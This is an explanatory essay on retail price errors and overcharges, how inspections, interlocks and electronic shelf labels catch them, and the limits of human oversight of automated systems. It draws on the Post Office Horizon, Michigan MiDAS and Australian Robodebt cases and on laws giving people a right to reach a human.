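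Kroger Hurts Families, a campaign group that obtained Kroger's Ohio records from inspectors, counted 474 overcharges and 170 undercharges in them. If overcharges and undercharges were equally likely, 644 errors would include about 322 overcharges, with a standard deviation of √644 ÷ 2, or about 12.7. The actual number is 12 standard deviations higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The errors are not fully independent, because one failed promotion can produce the same overcharge in several stores. But even if they came in groups of ten that all went the same way, the gap would still be 3.8 standard deviations, which would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

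The campaign group wanted to show that Kroger overcharges people, so its choice of records might have produced the imbalance. A collection of only failed inspections would be full of overcharges in North Carolina, where only overcharges count towards failure, but not necessarily in Ohio, where undercharges count too.

The handbook's exemption for intentional undercharges is a less obvious source of bias. A store that updates its labels and price file in the order that protects customers produces undercharges, which the inspector leaves out if the store documents them. The remaining errors may be mostly overcharges, so an inspector who wants to test whether errors favor the store should also record the exempt undercharges.

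A lopsided split between overcharges and undercharges shows that something biases the errors, but not that anyone intended the bias. Late labels alone could explain the Ohio records if about 74% of Kroger's price changes in that period were increases. Promotions could also cause a lopsided split. In the FTC's 1998 survey, 64% of errors on sale items were overcharges, compared with 39% on regular items, so a store with many promotions would tend to have more overcharges than undercharges.

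In the 1998 survey, errors on sale items and regular items nearly offset each other, giving totals of 1,825 overcharges and 1,769 undercharges. An inspector who looked only at those totals would have missed the problem with sale prices, so it is better to test sale and regular items separately. It also helps to add up the money. The undercharges came to $9,339 and the overcharges to $5,841, so the stores lost money overall despite making slightly more errors in their own favour.

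### Stores that know an inspector is coming

NIST recommends that an inspector introduce herself to the manager before a routine inspection and invite the staff to take part. This probably doesn't distort the result much, because the staff can't replace hundreds of outdated labels in the few minutes before she starts. But a store that learns the date a week ahead could scan every shelf the night before, and the inspection would then understate its usual error rate.

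Follow-up visits are harder to keep secret. NIST tells inspectors to warn a failing store that they will return, but not to say when. In North Carolina, a store that has failed a follow-up knows to expect another inspector about every 60 days until it passes. The Dollar General in Bolivia, North Carolina, had overcharge rates of 7.67% in July 2025, 10% in September, 8% in November and 3% in January 2026, and passed in March. Its pricing probably became more accurate, but the inspections can't show whether it stayed accurate once the visits became less frequent.

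Repeated inspections also give a store more chances to pass by luck. A store that stays at a 3% overcharge rate passes a 300-item check about 20% of the time, so it has about a 60% chance of passing at least one of four checks. NIST addresses this by keeping a store on the more frequent schedule until it passes twice in a row. A store at 3% has only about a 4% chance of passing both of any two consecutive 300-item checks.

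## Placing a human check where it can stop an error

By the time an inspector finds a wrong price, customers may have been paying it for months. A retailer can have someone check prices at three earlier points: at head office before it releases a price change, in the store before the new price takes effect, or at the till. These checks take very different amounts of work.

The table assumes a chain of 1,000 stores, each of which changes 400 prices and sells 7,000 items a week. It allows 15 seconds to check an entry in the price file or a sampled product, 10 seconds to scan a new label, and 5 seconds to compare an item at the till with a list of displayed prices. The sampling schedule of 25 items per store every 45 days comes from Dollar General's agreement with Ohio. The other numbers are illustrative.

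| Where the check is | Work per week, whole chain | Errors it can catch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Under 2 hours | Typing mistakes, wrong offer terms | Hours, before any store gets the change |
| Before the price goes live in the store | About 1,100 hours | Missing, late or misplaced labels | Until staff put up the label |
| At the moment of sale | About 9,700 hours | Any charge that differs from the displayed price, including failed coupons | Seconds per item, minutes per dispute |
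| Afterwards, by sampling | About 16 hours | Errors that happen to be in the sample | None for the price change, but errors last until someone finds them |

Checking prices before release takes less work because one correction protects every store. According to Supermarket News, Family Dollar's 2024 settlement with Ohio requires at least two people to confirm, when the company creates price tags, that the intended shelf price matches the intended charge. If each reviewer independently catches 60% of errors, the pair will catch 84%, but only 60%, at twice the cost, if the second approves whatever the first has approved. The second reviewer should therefore work from the approved price list without seeing the first one's decision.

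A reviewer at head office can't see when a store employee has failed to put up a label. Family Dollar's Ohio stores failed 83% of the inspections counted in the FTC's complaint, Kiplinger reports, though some of those inspections may predate the settlement.

Checking every item at the till would take too much labour, so stores wait for customers to object. The Ohio settlement requires Family Dollar to match the shelf price immediately when a customer points out a difference, and to correct the tag within 24 hours, according to The Tribune's *Yost allocates additional $250K for food pantries following settlement with Family Dollar* (2024). If the cashier corrects only that customer's bill and the product sells 20 times a day, up to 20 more people could pay the wrong price before anyone changes the tag. Lowering the price in the register immediately would protect them.

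Sampling takes little time, but it corrects very few errors. In a store with 8,000 labels, a check of 25 random items every 45 days would take about 39 years, on average, to reach a given wrong label. Its main use is to trigger a larger response. Journal-News' *Dollar General, Ohio AG reach agreement on price discrepancy policy; Lawsuit continues* describes Dollar General's version, in which at least five of the 25 items must be on promotion and more than two errors lead to a meeting between the district and store managers. If 5% of the sampled prices are wrong, only about 13% of checks lead to that meeting.

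A store can pass a government inspection and still have wrong prices. In the 2024 national survey, 1,508 of the 5,751 locations that passed had some wrong prices, according to the National Conference on Weights and Measures. Family Dollar's Ohio settlement requires a more thorough check of stores that fail three inspections in six months. Staff must check every item within seven days, which would take about 33 hours for 8,000 items at 15 seconds each.

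### The label-before-price interlock

Both federal complaints describe registers that raise prices on schedule whether or not the labels are ready, so a check just before a price takes effect would directly address this cause of errors. An interlock is a technical rule that blocks a step until a required condition is confirmed. According to Kelley Drye & Warren's summary, the proposed Family Dollar order would require one that stops registers from raising a price until the new price is correctly labelled. It would also require the company to log whether staff have placed the updated labels.

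One design that would meet both requirements works as follows for a jar going from $3.00 to $3.50:

1. Head office sends the new price to the store as pending. The register continues to charge $3.00.
2. An employee prints the $3.50 label and puts it up in place of the old one.
3. She scans the new label and then the barcode of a jar on the shelf above it. The software checks that they belong to the same product and that the label shows the pending price.
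4. The software logs the product, the time and the employee's name, and releases the new price to the register.
5. If she doesn't get to the jar, it stays at $3.00 and appears on the manager's list of unfinished labels.

Between the second and fourth steps, the label shows $3.50 while the register charges $3.00. NIST's exemption for intentional undercharges covers this difference, and the log would prove that the undercharge was intentional.

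Price cuts don't need to wait. If the register drops to the lower price before the label does, the store loses a little money, and some shoppers who would have bought at that price walk past, but nobody is overcharged. Until an employee confirms the label, the register should therefore charge

min(old price, new price).

The price rises when a promotion ends, so the register should keep charging the sale price until somebody has taken the sign down. The software also has to record how many places display the product. If a product is displayed both in its own aisle and at the end of another, confirming one label isn't enough, because the lowest displayed price is the correct one. Shelf scans don't cover prices in an app or a printed circular, so those prices need their own end dates in the system.

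The interlock also changes who pays for a late label. Suppose staff miss 32 price rises in a week, the average rise is 50 cents, and each product sells twice a day. Customers currently pay $224 too much over the following week. With the interlock, the store loses that $224 instead, and it could avoid the loss with about 27 minutes of an employee's time. That loss might persuade a chain that keeps staffing low to schedule the extra half-hour.

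That incentive is also the interlock's main weakness. A manager who wants the higher prices can tell staff to confirm every label on the list without checking, and an employee at the end of a shift may do so without being told. The register then raises the price above the old label, as it did before the interlock. This is worse in one respect, because the store now has a record that the label is correct and less reason to look at it.

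Requiring a scan makes false confirmations harder but not impossible, since an employee could scan a stack of new labels and a few jars in the back room. Some false confirmations can be detected from the log. If replacing a label takes about 50 seconds, 400 confirmations in ten minutes can't all have been made at the shelf. Someone from outside the store can also recheck 20 confirmed labels at random. If 10% of confirmations are false, this gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. The proposed order requires two audits a year by people who don't work at the store, which is too few to catch false confirmations confined to a single week but could catch them if they are habitual.

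An imperfect interlock would still prevent most late-label overcharges. If staff miss 10% of labels and falsely confirm a quarter of those, the share of price rises that lead to an overcharge falls from 10% to 2.5%. But if the company keeps a way to force prices live when labels are late, managers will be tempted to use it every week. Each use should therefore need a named person's approval and appear in the log.

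### Replacing the human step with electronic labels

Electronic shelf labels remove most of this work by letting a central computer change the shelf price. According to Hamberger (2026), in *Walmart Gears Up for Chain-Wide ESL Roll-Out*, Walmart had installed them in 2,300 of its 5,200 US stores by March 2026 and planned to finish the rest within a year, at a total cost of around $1 billion. That comes to about $192,000 per store. In the older study of supermarkets, a store made 3,916 paper price changes a week at 52 cents each, or about $106,000 a year. At those rates the labels would pay for themselves in under two years, not counting maintenance.

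A small discount store has less to gain. If a typical Walmart store carries about 120,000 products, the company is spending roughly $1.60 on each, and 8,000 labels would cost about $12,800 at that rate. A store that changes 400 paper labels a week, at 50 seconds each and $15 an hour, spends about $4,300 a year on wages for that work. The labels would take about three years to pay for themselves, and longer in a store that leaves some of its paper labels unchanged, because it already spends less on changing them.

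Retailers expect electronic labels to improve accuracy as well as lower costs. *In Defense of Digital Price Tags* (2026), published by RILA, a trade association of large retailers, argues that the labels reduce the mismatches that arise when people replace thousands of paper ones. The mechanism is sound, but RILA has an interest in the answer, and an inspection would be better evidence. Walmart's programme began in 2024, the year inspectors found 1.8% of prices wrong in supercentres, so a new survey could compare stores with and without the labels.

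Some errors would remain. A label can be linked to the wrong product. To guard against this, a Walmart employee scans each tag with an app to confirm the match, as Index.vn's *Walmart rolls out digital shelf labels in US stores* describes. Shoppers can put a jar back on the wrong shelf, and coupons can fail at the register. If the data feed reaches the labels but not the registers, hundreds of shelf prices may differ from the register prices at once.

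Electronic labels make typing mistakes harder to catch. With paper labels, an employee holding a $35.90 tag for a jar might wonder whether the price should be $3.59. With electronic labels, the mistake can reach the shelf and the register without anybody seeing it. A retailer that removes the human check in the store therefore needs a better one before prices are released.

Critics worry more about how fast prices could change. They fear surge pricing, in which a store raises prices when demand is high. PYMNTS's *Walmart's Digital Price Tags Face Pushback From Lawmakers* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would ban the labels in grocery stores larger than 10,000 square feet, which covers nearly every Walmart, and a plan in the House to outlaw them. Modern Retail's *'It's not our approach'* (2026) reported that when Walmart's US chief operating officer was asked about such practices in June,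 he said they weren't company policy but added, "Never is a long time, so I'm loath to say never." Associated Press' *Walmart says it's not using personal information to set prices* (2026) reported that the chief executive later promised the company would not set prices by the time of day or by who the customer is.

The best evidence so far comes from economists who studied Schnucks, a grocery chain based in St. Louis. Rady School of Management's *New Research Debunks Fears of Supermarket Surge Pricing with Electronic Shelf Labels* (2025) reports that they analysed more than 180 million observations of individual products. According to TechSpot's *New study finds little evidence of surge pricing*, 0.005% of products had a temporary price rise on a given day before the chain adopted electronic shelf labels in 2022, and the share rose by 0.0006 percentage points afterwards. In a store with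 100,000 products, that would be a rise from 5 a day to 5.6. About 4.5% of prices changed on an average day, and Coupons in the News' *Nothing to Fear Here* (2025) reports that this share also barely changed.

The study makes it hard to argue that electronic labels automatically lead to surge pricing. But it covers only one chain, and a company planning to raise prices at busy times would probably not start while legislators were watching. The labels make surge pricing cheap to implement, but whether a store adopts it depends on competition and the law.

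Fast changes would cause pricing errors even if no store ever surged. Suppose a store spreads its 4.5% of daily changes over 15 opening hours, and a shopper pays for each item an average of 20 minutes after picking it up. In a basket of 40 items, the expected number of prices that change in between is

40 × 0.045 × 20/900 = 0.04,

or one in every 25 baskets. The shopper would have read the label correctly and, for a price rise, paid more than it showed, with the old price gone from the shelf when she went back to look. Walmart avoids this by updating prices only outside shopping hours, as Hamberger notes. A law could require the same of every store, or make registers honour the lower price for a few hours after a rise. Either rule would deal with the problem more precisely than a ban on the labels, which would also bring back the work that thinly staffed stores fail to finish. Maryland's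 2026 law takes another route: it bans higher grocery prices based on a shopper's personal data but still allows several price changes a day.

### Sending only unusual changes to a person

A large retailer can't have somebody study every entry in the price file, so it may release routine changes automatically and hold unusual ones for approval. Common triggers are a large percentage change and a price below what the store paid for the product. Consider a jar that sells for $3.49 and that head office means to raise to $3.59, with a threshold of 20% in either direction:

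| What happens | Old price | New price | Change | Held for review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal point one place too far right | $3.49 | $35.90 | +929% | Yes |
| Decimal point one place too far left | $3.49 | $0.36 | −90% | Yes |
| Last two digits swapped | $3.49 | $3.95 | +13% | No |
| Offer ends but the sale sign stays up | $2.99 | $3.49 | +17% | No |
| Genuine half-price offer | $3.49 | $1.75 | −50% | Yes |

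A misplaced decimal point multiplies or divides the price by ten, so almost any threshold catches it. A 20% threshold misses the expired promotion, and lowering it to 10% wouldn't help much, because a reviewer would see the jar returning from $2.99 to its normal price of $3.49 and rightly approve the change. The price file is correct, but the sign in the store is wrong. Only someone looking at the shelf can discover that, so catching this error requires the interlock.

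A rule on price rises also flags many promotions that end properly. When a product returns to full price after a discount of *c*, it rises by

*c* ÷ (1 − *c*).

A test that flags price rises above 20% will flag the end of any offer that cut the price by more than a sixth. After a week of ordinary 25% offers, the reviewer gets a long list of 33% rises, nearly all correct, and may start approving them by habit. When a price returns exactly to its pre-offer level, the system could skip the percentage test and ask the store to confirm the label instead.

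Small price rises can add up to a large one without any of them reaching the threshold. Three rises of 15% increase a price by 52%, so the software should compare each new price with the one from a few months earlier as well as with the latest. The below-cost rule catches only prices that are too low, so it mainly protects the retailer. A company with no other rule will catch the jar at 36 cents but miss it at $35.90.

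### Whether a human in the loop makes a system safe

Companies and governments often respond to worries about automation by promising that a person will review the output. Ben Green examined 41 such government policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people are mostly unable to do this job, because they follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. He argued that the policies therefore make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame from the officials who chose a system to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

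Green wrote about decisions such as who receives benefits or goes to jail, but the pattern is recognisable in retail. A chain that says it expects employees to correct wrong prices has a policy of human oversight. But if those employees work alone and can't see the shelf from the till, the policy mostly helps the company explain the overcharges afterwards.

Whether a reviewer improves a system depends on her false alarms as well as her catches. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones she corrects, and *f* the share of right ones she changes to wrong. She reduces the number of errors only if

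*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If 2% of prices are wrong and a human checker corrects 60% of those, she introduces more errors than she fixes once she changes more than about 1.2% of the correct prices to wrong ones. This threshold falls as the system becomes more accurate. Similarly, the pathology experts who saw an AI's advice changed more judgements from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

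*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany received AI recommendations on hiring and lending. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one, so their oversight did little to prevent discrimination.

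These averages may not apply to price checks. Most of the experiments asked for a judgement, while an employee confirming a label compares two numbers and can look again if she is unsure, so *f* is close to zero. She also has information the software lacks, because she can see what is on the shelf. This meets the condition under which combinations tend to do well. A cashier asked to judge from memory whether $6.19 is the right price for eggs doesn't meet that condition.

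*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists four conditions for oversight to work: the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes institutions that check them too. The random recheck of confirmed labels is a small example of such a check.

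The disagreement with Green is narrower than it looks, because he didn't propose removing people. He wanted an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before it uses the algorithm. A retailer could meet the first requirement by planting errors and publishing the share its reviewers catch, but it couldn't cite the reviewers' presence as evidence.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

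Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, notice malfunctions, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, which is a stricter version of Family Dollar's two-person rule.

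The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, as the forewarned students in Skitka's flight simulator showed. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is closer to what a lone shop assistant lacks.

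These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act's list covers AI that sets prices for life and health insurance, along with uses such as credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits, but not AI that sets retail prices. An ordinary register probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it looks up a stored price rather than inferring one. A European shopper who is overcharged at the till has to rely on consumer and price-display law.

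## Giving people a way to reach someone who can overrule the system

The AI Act's oversight duties concern people who work for the organisation running the system. A shopper or benefit claimant who thinks the system has made a mistake needs a person she can reach from outside. That fallback works only if it meets five conditions:

1. **She can find it.** The receipt, screen or letter that contains the mistake also tells her whom to contact.
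2. **It answers in time.** At a till, that means before she pays or leaves the shop.
3. **It sees the underlying records.** The reviewer can look at the shelf label or the history of price changes, and not only at the disputed figure.
4. **It has authority to reverse the result.** The reviewer can change the charge or cancel the debt without asking somebody the customer can't reach.
5. **She doesn't bear the loss while waiting.** The operator holds off collecting the disputed amount until somebody has checked it.

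A store can test its human fallback by having someone call the number on a receipt about a $2 overcharge and note where the attempt fails. Designers can easily overlook how quickly the reviewer responds because it has nothing to do with the reviewer's skill, but a store that already has the customer's money has little reason to hurry.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon combined a shop till with an accounting system. The Post Office began installing it in 1999, and the computer company Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Sub-postmasters, self-employed shopkeepers who ran a post office counter under contract, used it in most branches. Horizon recorded each stamp sold and each pension paid out, and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

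Suppose a customer pays in £1,000 and a fault makes the software record the deposit twice. The system now shows £2,000 in the till, but the till contains only £1,000, so the branch seems to have lost £1,000 that never existed. Sub-postmasters could print a list of recent transactions but couldn't see Fujitsu's error logs, so they had no good way to tell a software fault from their own mistake or theft by an assistant. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

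The contract made sub-postmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any loss their assistants caused. But the Post Office demanded payment of any shortfall Horizon reported, without first showing that anyone at the branch had caused it. Sub-postmasters couldn't start a new accounting period without accepting the balance, and from 2005 they could no longer set a disputed sum aside in a local suspense account. Some who couldn't pay signed accounts stating that the cash was there, which exposed them to charges of false accounting.

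Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline about 90 times over shortfalls totalling roughly £25,000. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself. In 2007 the High Court held that because he had signed the accounts, he had to show that they were wrong. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him.

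Castleton could reach the helpline, but its staff couldn't see what had gone wrong inside Horizon or cancel the debt. The people who could cancel it worked for the Post Office, which was claiming the money. The Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many of the criminal cases itself, even though it was the supposed victim.

About 1,000 people faced prosecution, and only 50 to 60 avoided conviction, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. About 236 went to prison. Many others lost their contracts or paid shortfalls out of their savings.

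The errors came to light because sub-postmasters joined together. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in a dispute over shortfalls, helped to found a campaign group in 2009, and more than 500 sub-postmasters later sued together. The lawsuit gave their experts access to Fujitsu's error records, which each sub-postmaster had needed from the first phone call. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so. The Post Office settled for £58 million, most of which went on legal fees. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own.

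In July 2025, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of a public inquiry's final report, which found that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that the older version of Horizon was capable of error. Yet he said the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (quoted in Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*). Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

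That volume covers only the human cost and compensation. In July, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes, on how the scandal unfolded, were still some months away. The police are waiting for them before recommending any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026).

Sub-postmasters have borne the loss throughout. By the end of September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. It did not announce independent reviews until October 2026, for people who thought their fixed-sum offer was too low or who had been offered nothing for lack of evidence, some of whom had been waiting for more than 20 years.

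### Presuming that the computer works

From 1984, anyone using a computer's output as evidence in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that rule, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this position as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side has to prove that it worked.

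Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the system. Computer Weekly also reported that BCS, the professional body for computing, told the ministry that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to get system logs and error reports.

It's less clear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. In *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a Post Office Scandal journalist reports knowing of no sub-postmaster's case in which anybody quoted it. It may still have mattered, since a court need not cite an assumption that nobody challenges. But Castleton lost because he had signed the accounts, and abolishing the presumption would not have changed that. The contract and the missing logs probably did at least as much harm.

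The old rule didn't give much protection either. An expert witness who commented on the same article recalled a well-known case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. A store detective can say that the tills seemed to work, but sub-postmasters' tills usually seemed to work too.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have removed the presumption and let courts admit disputed computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. The ministry had worried about the effect on the courts, because so many prosecutions use evidence produced by software. It proposed limiting any reform to output that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, responded to the concern about the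 courts by saying that France, Germany and India all have stricter rules and that their criminal courts "have not ground to a halt", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026).

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister indicated that she would deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system behind it. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), made that June, did not change the parts on disclosure, expert evidence and hearsay. Until the rules give defendants proper access to the system, a cashier whose employer accuses her of theft based on the till's records is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster.

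The Post Office is also still defending old computer evidence. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that it has opposed the first appeal over Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon (Parallel Parliament). The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent the claimant a questionnaire when the two differed. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at the case. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

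Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to an old address, or to an online account they had stopped checking when they found work. Some learned of the finding only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages, after the 30-day appeal period had ended. MiDAS therefore failed three conditions: people couldn't find the fallback, it came too late, and they paid while they waited.

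The state later reviewed the findings issued up to August 2015. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the difference in error rates doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed.

Lawyers for the claimants exposed the problem by comparing cases. A federal lawsuit in 2015 put pressure on the agency, which stopped the automatic findings that year. Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

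### Australia's Robodebt

The mistake in Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2016 to 2019, was simpler. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly totals. The system divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averaged A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system calculated that she had under-reported her income by A$1,000 every time she truthfully reported earning nothing. To clear herself, she had to produce payslips that might be several years old. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters hadn't included the number of the dedicated helpline.

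Robodebt did have reviewers who could overrule it. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, but it kept using the method. Carney's ruling cancelled only the debt he was reviewing, and because the tribunal didn't publish such decisions, other recipients had no way to learn of it.

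The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid organisation. The government conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. It later promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

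Carney's rulings, like a cashier's correction that leaves the old label on the shelf, resolved individual cases but left the cause in place. When a failed data feed caused wrong prices at Walmart self-checkouts in 2024, refunding one shopper did not stop the next from being charged the wrong price. Anyone with the authority to reverse a result should therefore also be able to halt whatever caused it, or at least have a duty to report it to someone who can.

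### Laws that put staff back at the checkout

In June 2026 Rhode Island became the first US state to set staffing levels for self-checkout. From 1 January 2027, grocery stores must keep one staffed lane open for every three self-checkouts in operation, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *President Lawson, Rep. Cotter bill to establish limits on grocery self-checkouts signed* (2026). Employees who monitor the machines must have no other duties, and at least one staffed lane must stay open at all hours, according to PaymentsJournal's *Rhode Island’s Self-Checkout Law Could Become a National Model*.

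Long Beach, California, has enforced an ordinance since September 2025 that requires one dedicated employee for every three self-checkouts and at least one staffed lane, and limits self-checkout to 15 items, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Long Beach mandates staffing for self-checkout stations* (2025). A Californian bill, summarised by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, would require a staffed lane wherever a shop offers self-checkout. Kiosk Marketplace's *Connecticut seeks to limit self-checkout kiosks* (2026) describes a stricter proposal that would require one staffed lane for every two machines and allow no more than eight machines in a store. Bills in two other states failed when the legislatures adjourned, according to the employment law firm Littler.

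Supporters have several aims, but accurate pricing isn't a prominent one. Long Beach wanted to reduce theft and improve service. A grocery workers' union backed the Rhode Island law, Payments Dive reported. The law ensures that "those who want to check out with a human can do so", according to a statement quoted by Legal Newsline. The sponsors had to compromise, according to the same article. Their 2023 version required one staffed till for every self-checkout, and their 2025 version required one for every two.

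These laws help with the first two conditions, because a shopper can see the employee and reach her quickly. But an attendant with three machines, as in Long Beach, would still probably get another call during a four-minute price dispute, under the earlier example's assumptions. A staffing ratio doesn't let her see the shelf price or give her authority to override the register. A shop can also comply by switching machines off instead of adding staff. A Rhode Island grocer with one cashier on duty may run three self-checkouts, so a thinly staffed shop could end up with longer queues and no extra help.

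It is too early to know the effects in Rhode Island, and a fall in theft in Long Beach would not show whether refunds had changed. A regulator could test that directly by sending shoppers to dispute a real overcharge in the same stores before and after January 2027.

### When there is no other shop

The risk of losing customers should give a store a reason to correct pricing errors, but that risk is lowest where Dollar General does most of its business. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, told WHQR that 80 percent of the company's stores are in towns with fewer than 20,000 people. Some of those towns have other grocers, so the figure doesn't measure how many customers lack a choice, but the company tells investors that other retailers often underserve the households it targets.

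Even a shopper with a car may be right to stay. If the next store is 15 miles away and fuel costs 12 cents a mile, the round trip costs $3.60. The FTC's four test baskets at Dollar General cost an average of $3.39 too much, so a shopper overcharged by that amount would lose money by leaving, even without counting her time. The store can therefore overcharge such customers by about $3.60 a visit before they have a financial reason to shop elsewhere.

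Waiting for a refund is also harder when money is tight. Families with incomes below $35,000 provide about 60% of the chain's revenue, according to the federal lawsuit. Jackson described customers who arrive with the exact amount for eggs, milk and bread, and have to put something back when the total comes out higher. A refund the following week comes too late for that night's meal, so these shoppers need a way to get the price corrected at the till.

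Sub-postmasters had even less chance of going elsewhere. Many had put their savings into the shop, and the Post Office required them to use Horizon.

### Legal rights to a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts decisions made about people solely by automated processing when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only in limited cases, such as when a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

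The UK replaced its version of the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions on wider grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. Because the law now prevents fewer automated decisions, it relies more on people being able to contest them and reach a human afterwards.

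Neither version would normally cover a $2 overcharge. The sum is too small to count as a significant effect, and the register looks up a product's price and makes no decision about the shopper. A fraud finding like those in Michigan would be covered. Horizon is a harder case, because the software calculated the shortfall but people decided to demand the money and prosecute.

Spain's customer service law, passed in December 2025, comes much closer. It covers large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and phone lines, and gives them a year to adapt. Companies must answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average and let customers speak to a person on request. They have 15 working days to resolve most complaints and five for wrongful charges. A shopper whom a large supermarket chain overcharged by €2 could use the law. But she would already have paid, and the person who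 answers might be no more able to check the shelf price than the cashier was.

US federal rules cover only the federal government's own systems. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells agencies that use "high-impact" AI to offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. The memo wouldn't have applied to MiDAS, which a state ran. It doesn't apply to shops either, so an overcharged American shopper has to rely on the store's own policy and on consumer protection officials. Jackson asks customers to report overcharges whether or not they get a refund.

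### What a fallback would cost

Retailers can fairly object that staff are expensive. At $15 an hour, one extra employee for 14 hours a day costs about $77,000 a year. If a small store sells $2 million of goods a year and overcharges customers by 1.5% of the bill, as in the Wisconsin inspections, they lose about $30,000. Hiring somebody solely to settle price disputes would cost more than twice as much as the errors, and customers would probably pay for it through higher prices.

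Instead of relying on someone in the store, a chain could print a phone number on every till and receipt. The people who answer could look at a photograph of the label, see when the price last changed and lower it in the register. Dollar General logged about 25 complaints a day about marked prices across all its stores. If a hundred times as many customers called and each call took ten minutes, the chain would need about 60 people a day, at a cost of roughly 30 cents per store per day. If a store overcharged ten customers a day and they all called, its daily cost would rise to about $25, still far less than an extra employee. The line would need spare staff for busy hours, but each call that got a label fixed would prevent others.

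Checking a small claim often costs more than paying it. Let *a* be the amount the customer asks for, *k* the cost of checking and *q* the share of claims that are false. Paying without a check is cheaper when

*q* × *a* < *k*.

A four-minute walk to the shelf costs $1 in wages, so a store should pay a $2 claim on the spot unless more than half of such claims are false. For a $20 claim the limit is 5%, so a check is more likely to be worthwhile. Some customers would abuse instant refunds, but the store can log each refund and look more closely at anyone who claims unusually often. It should still check the label after paying.

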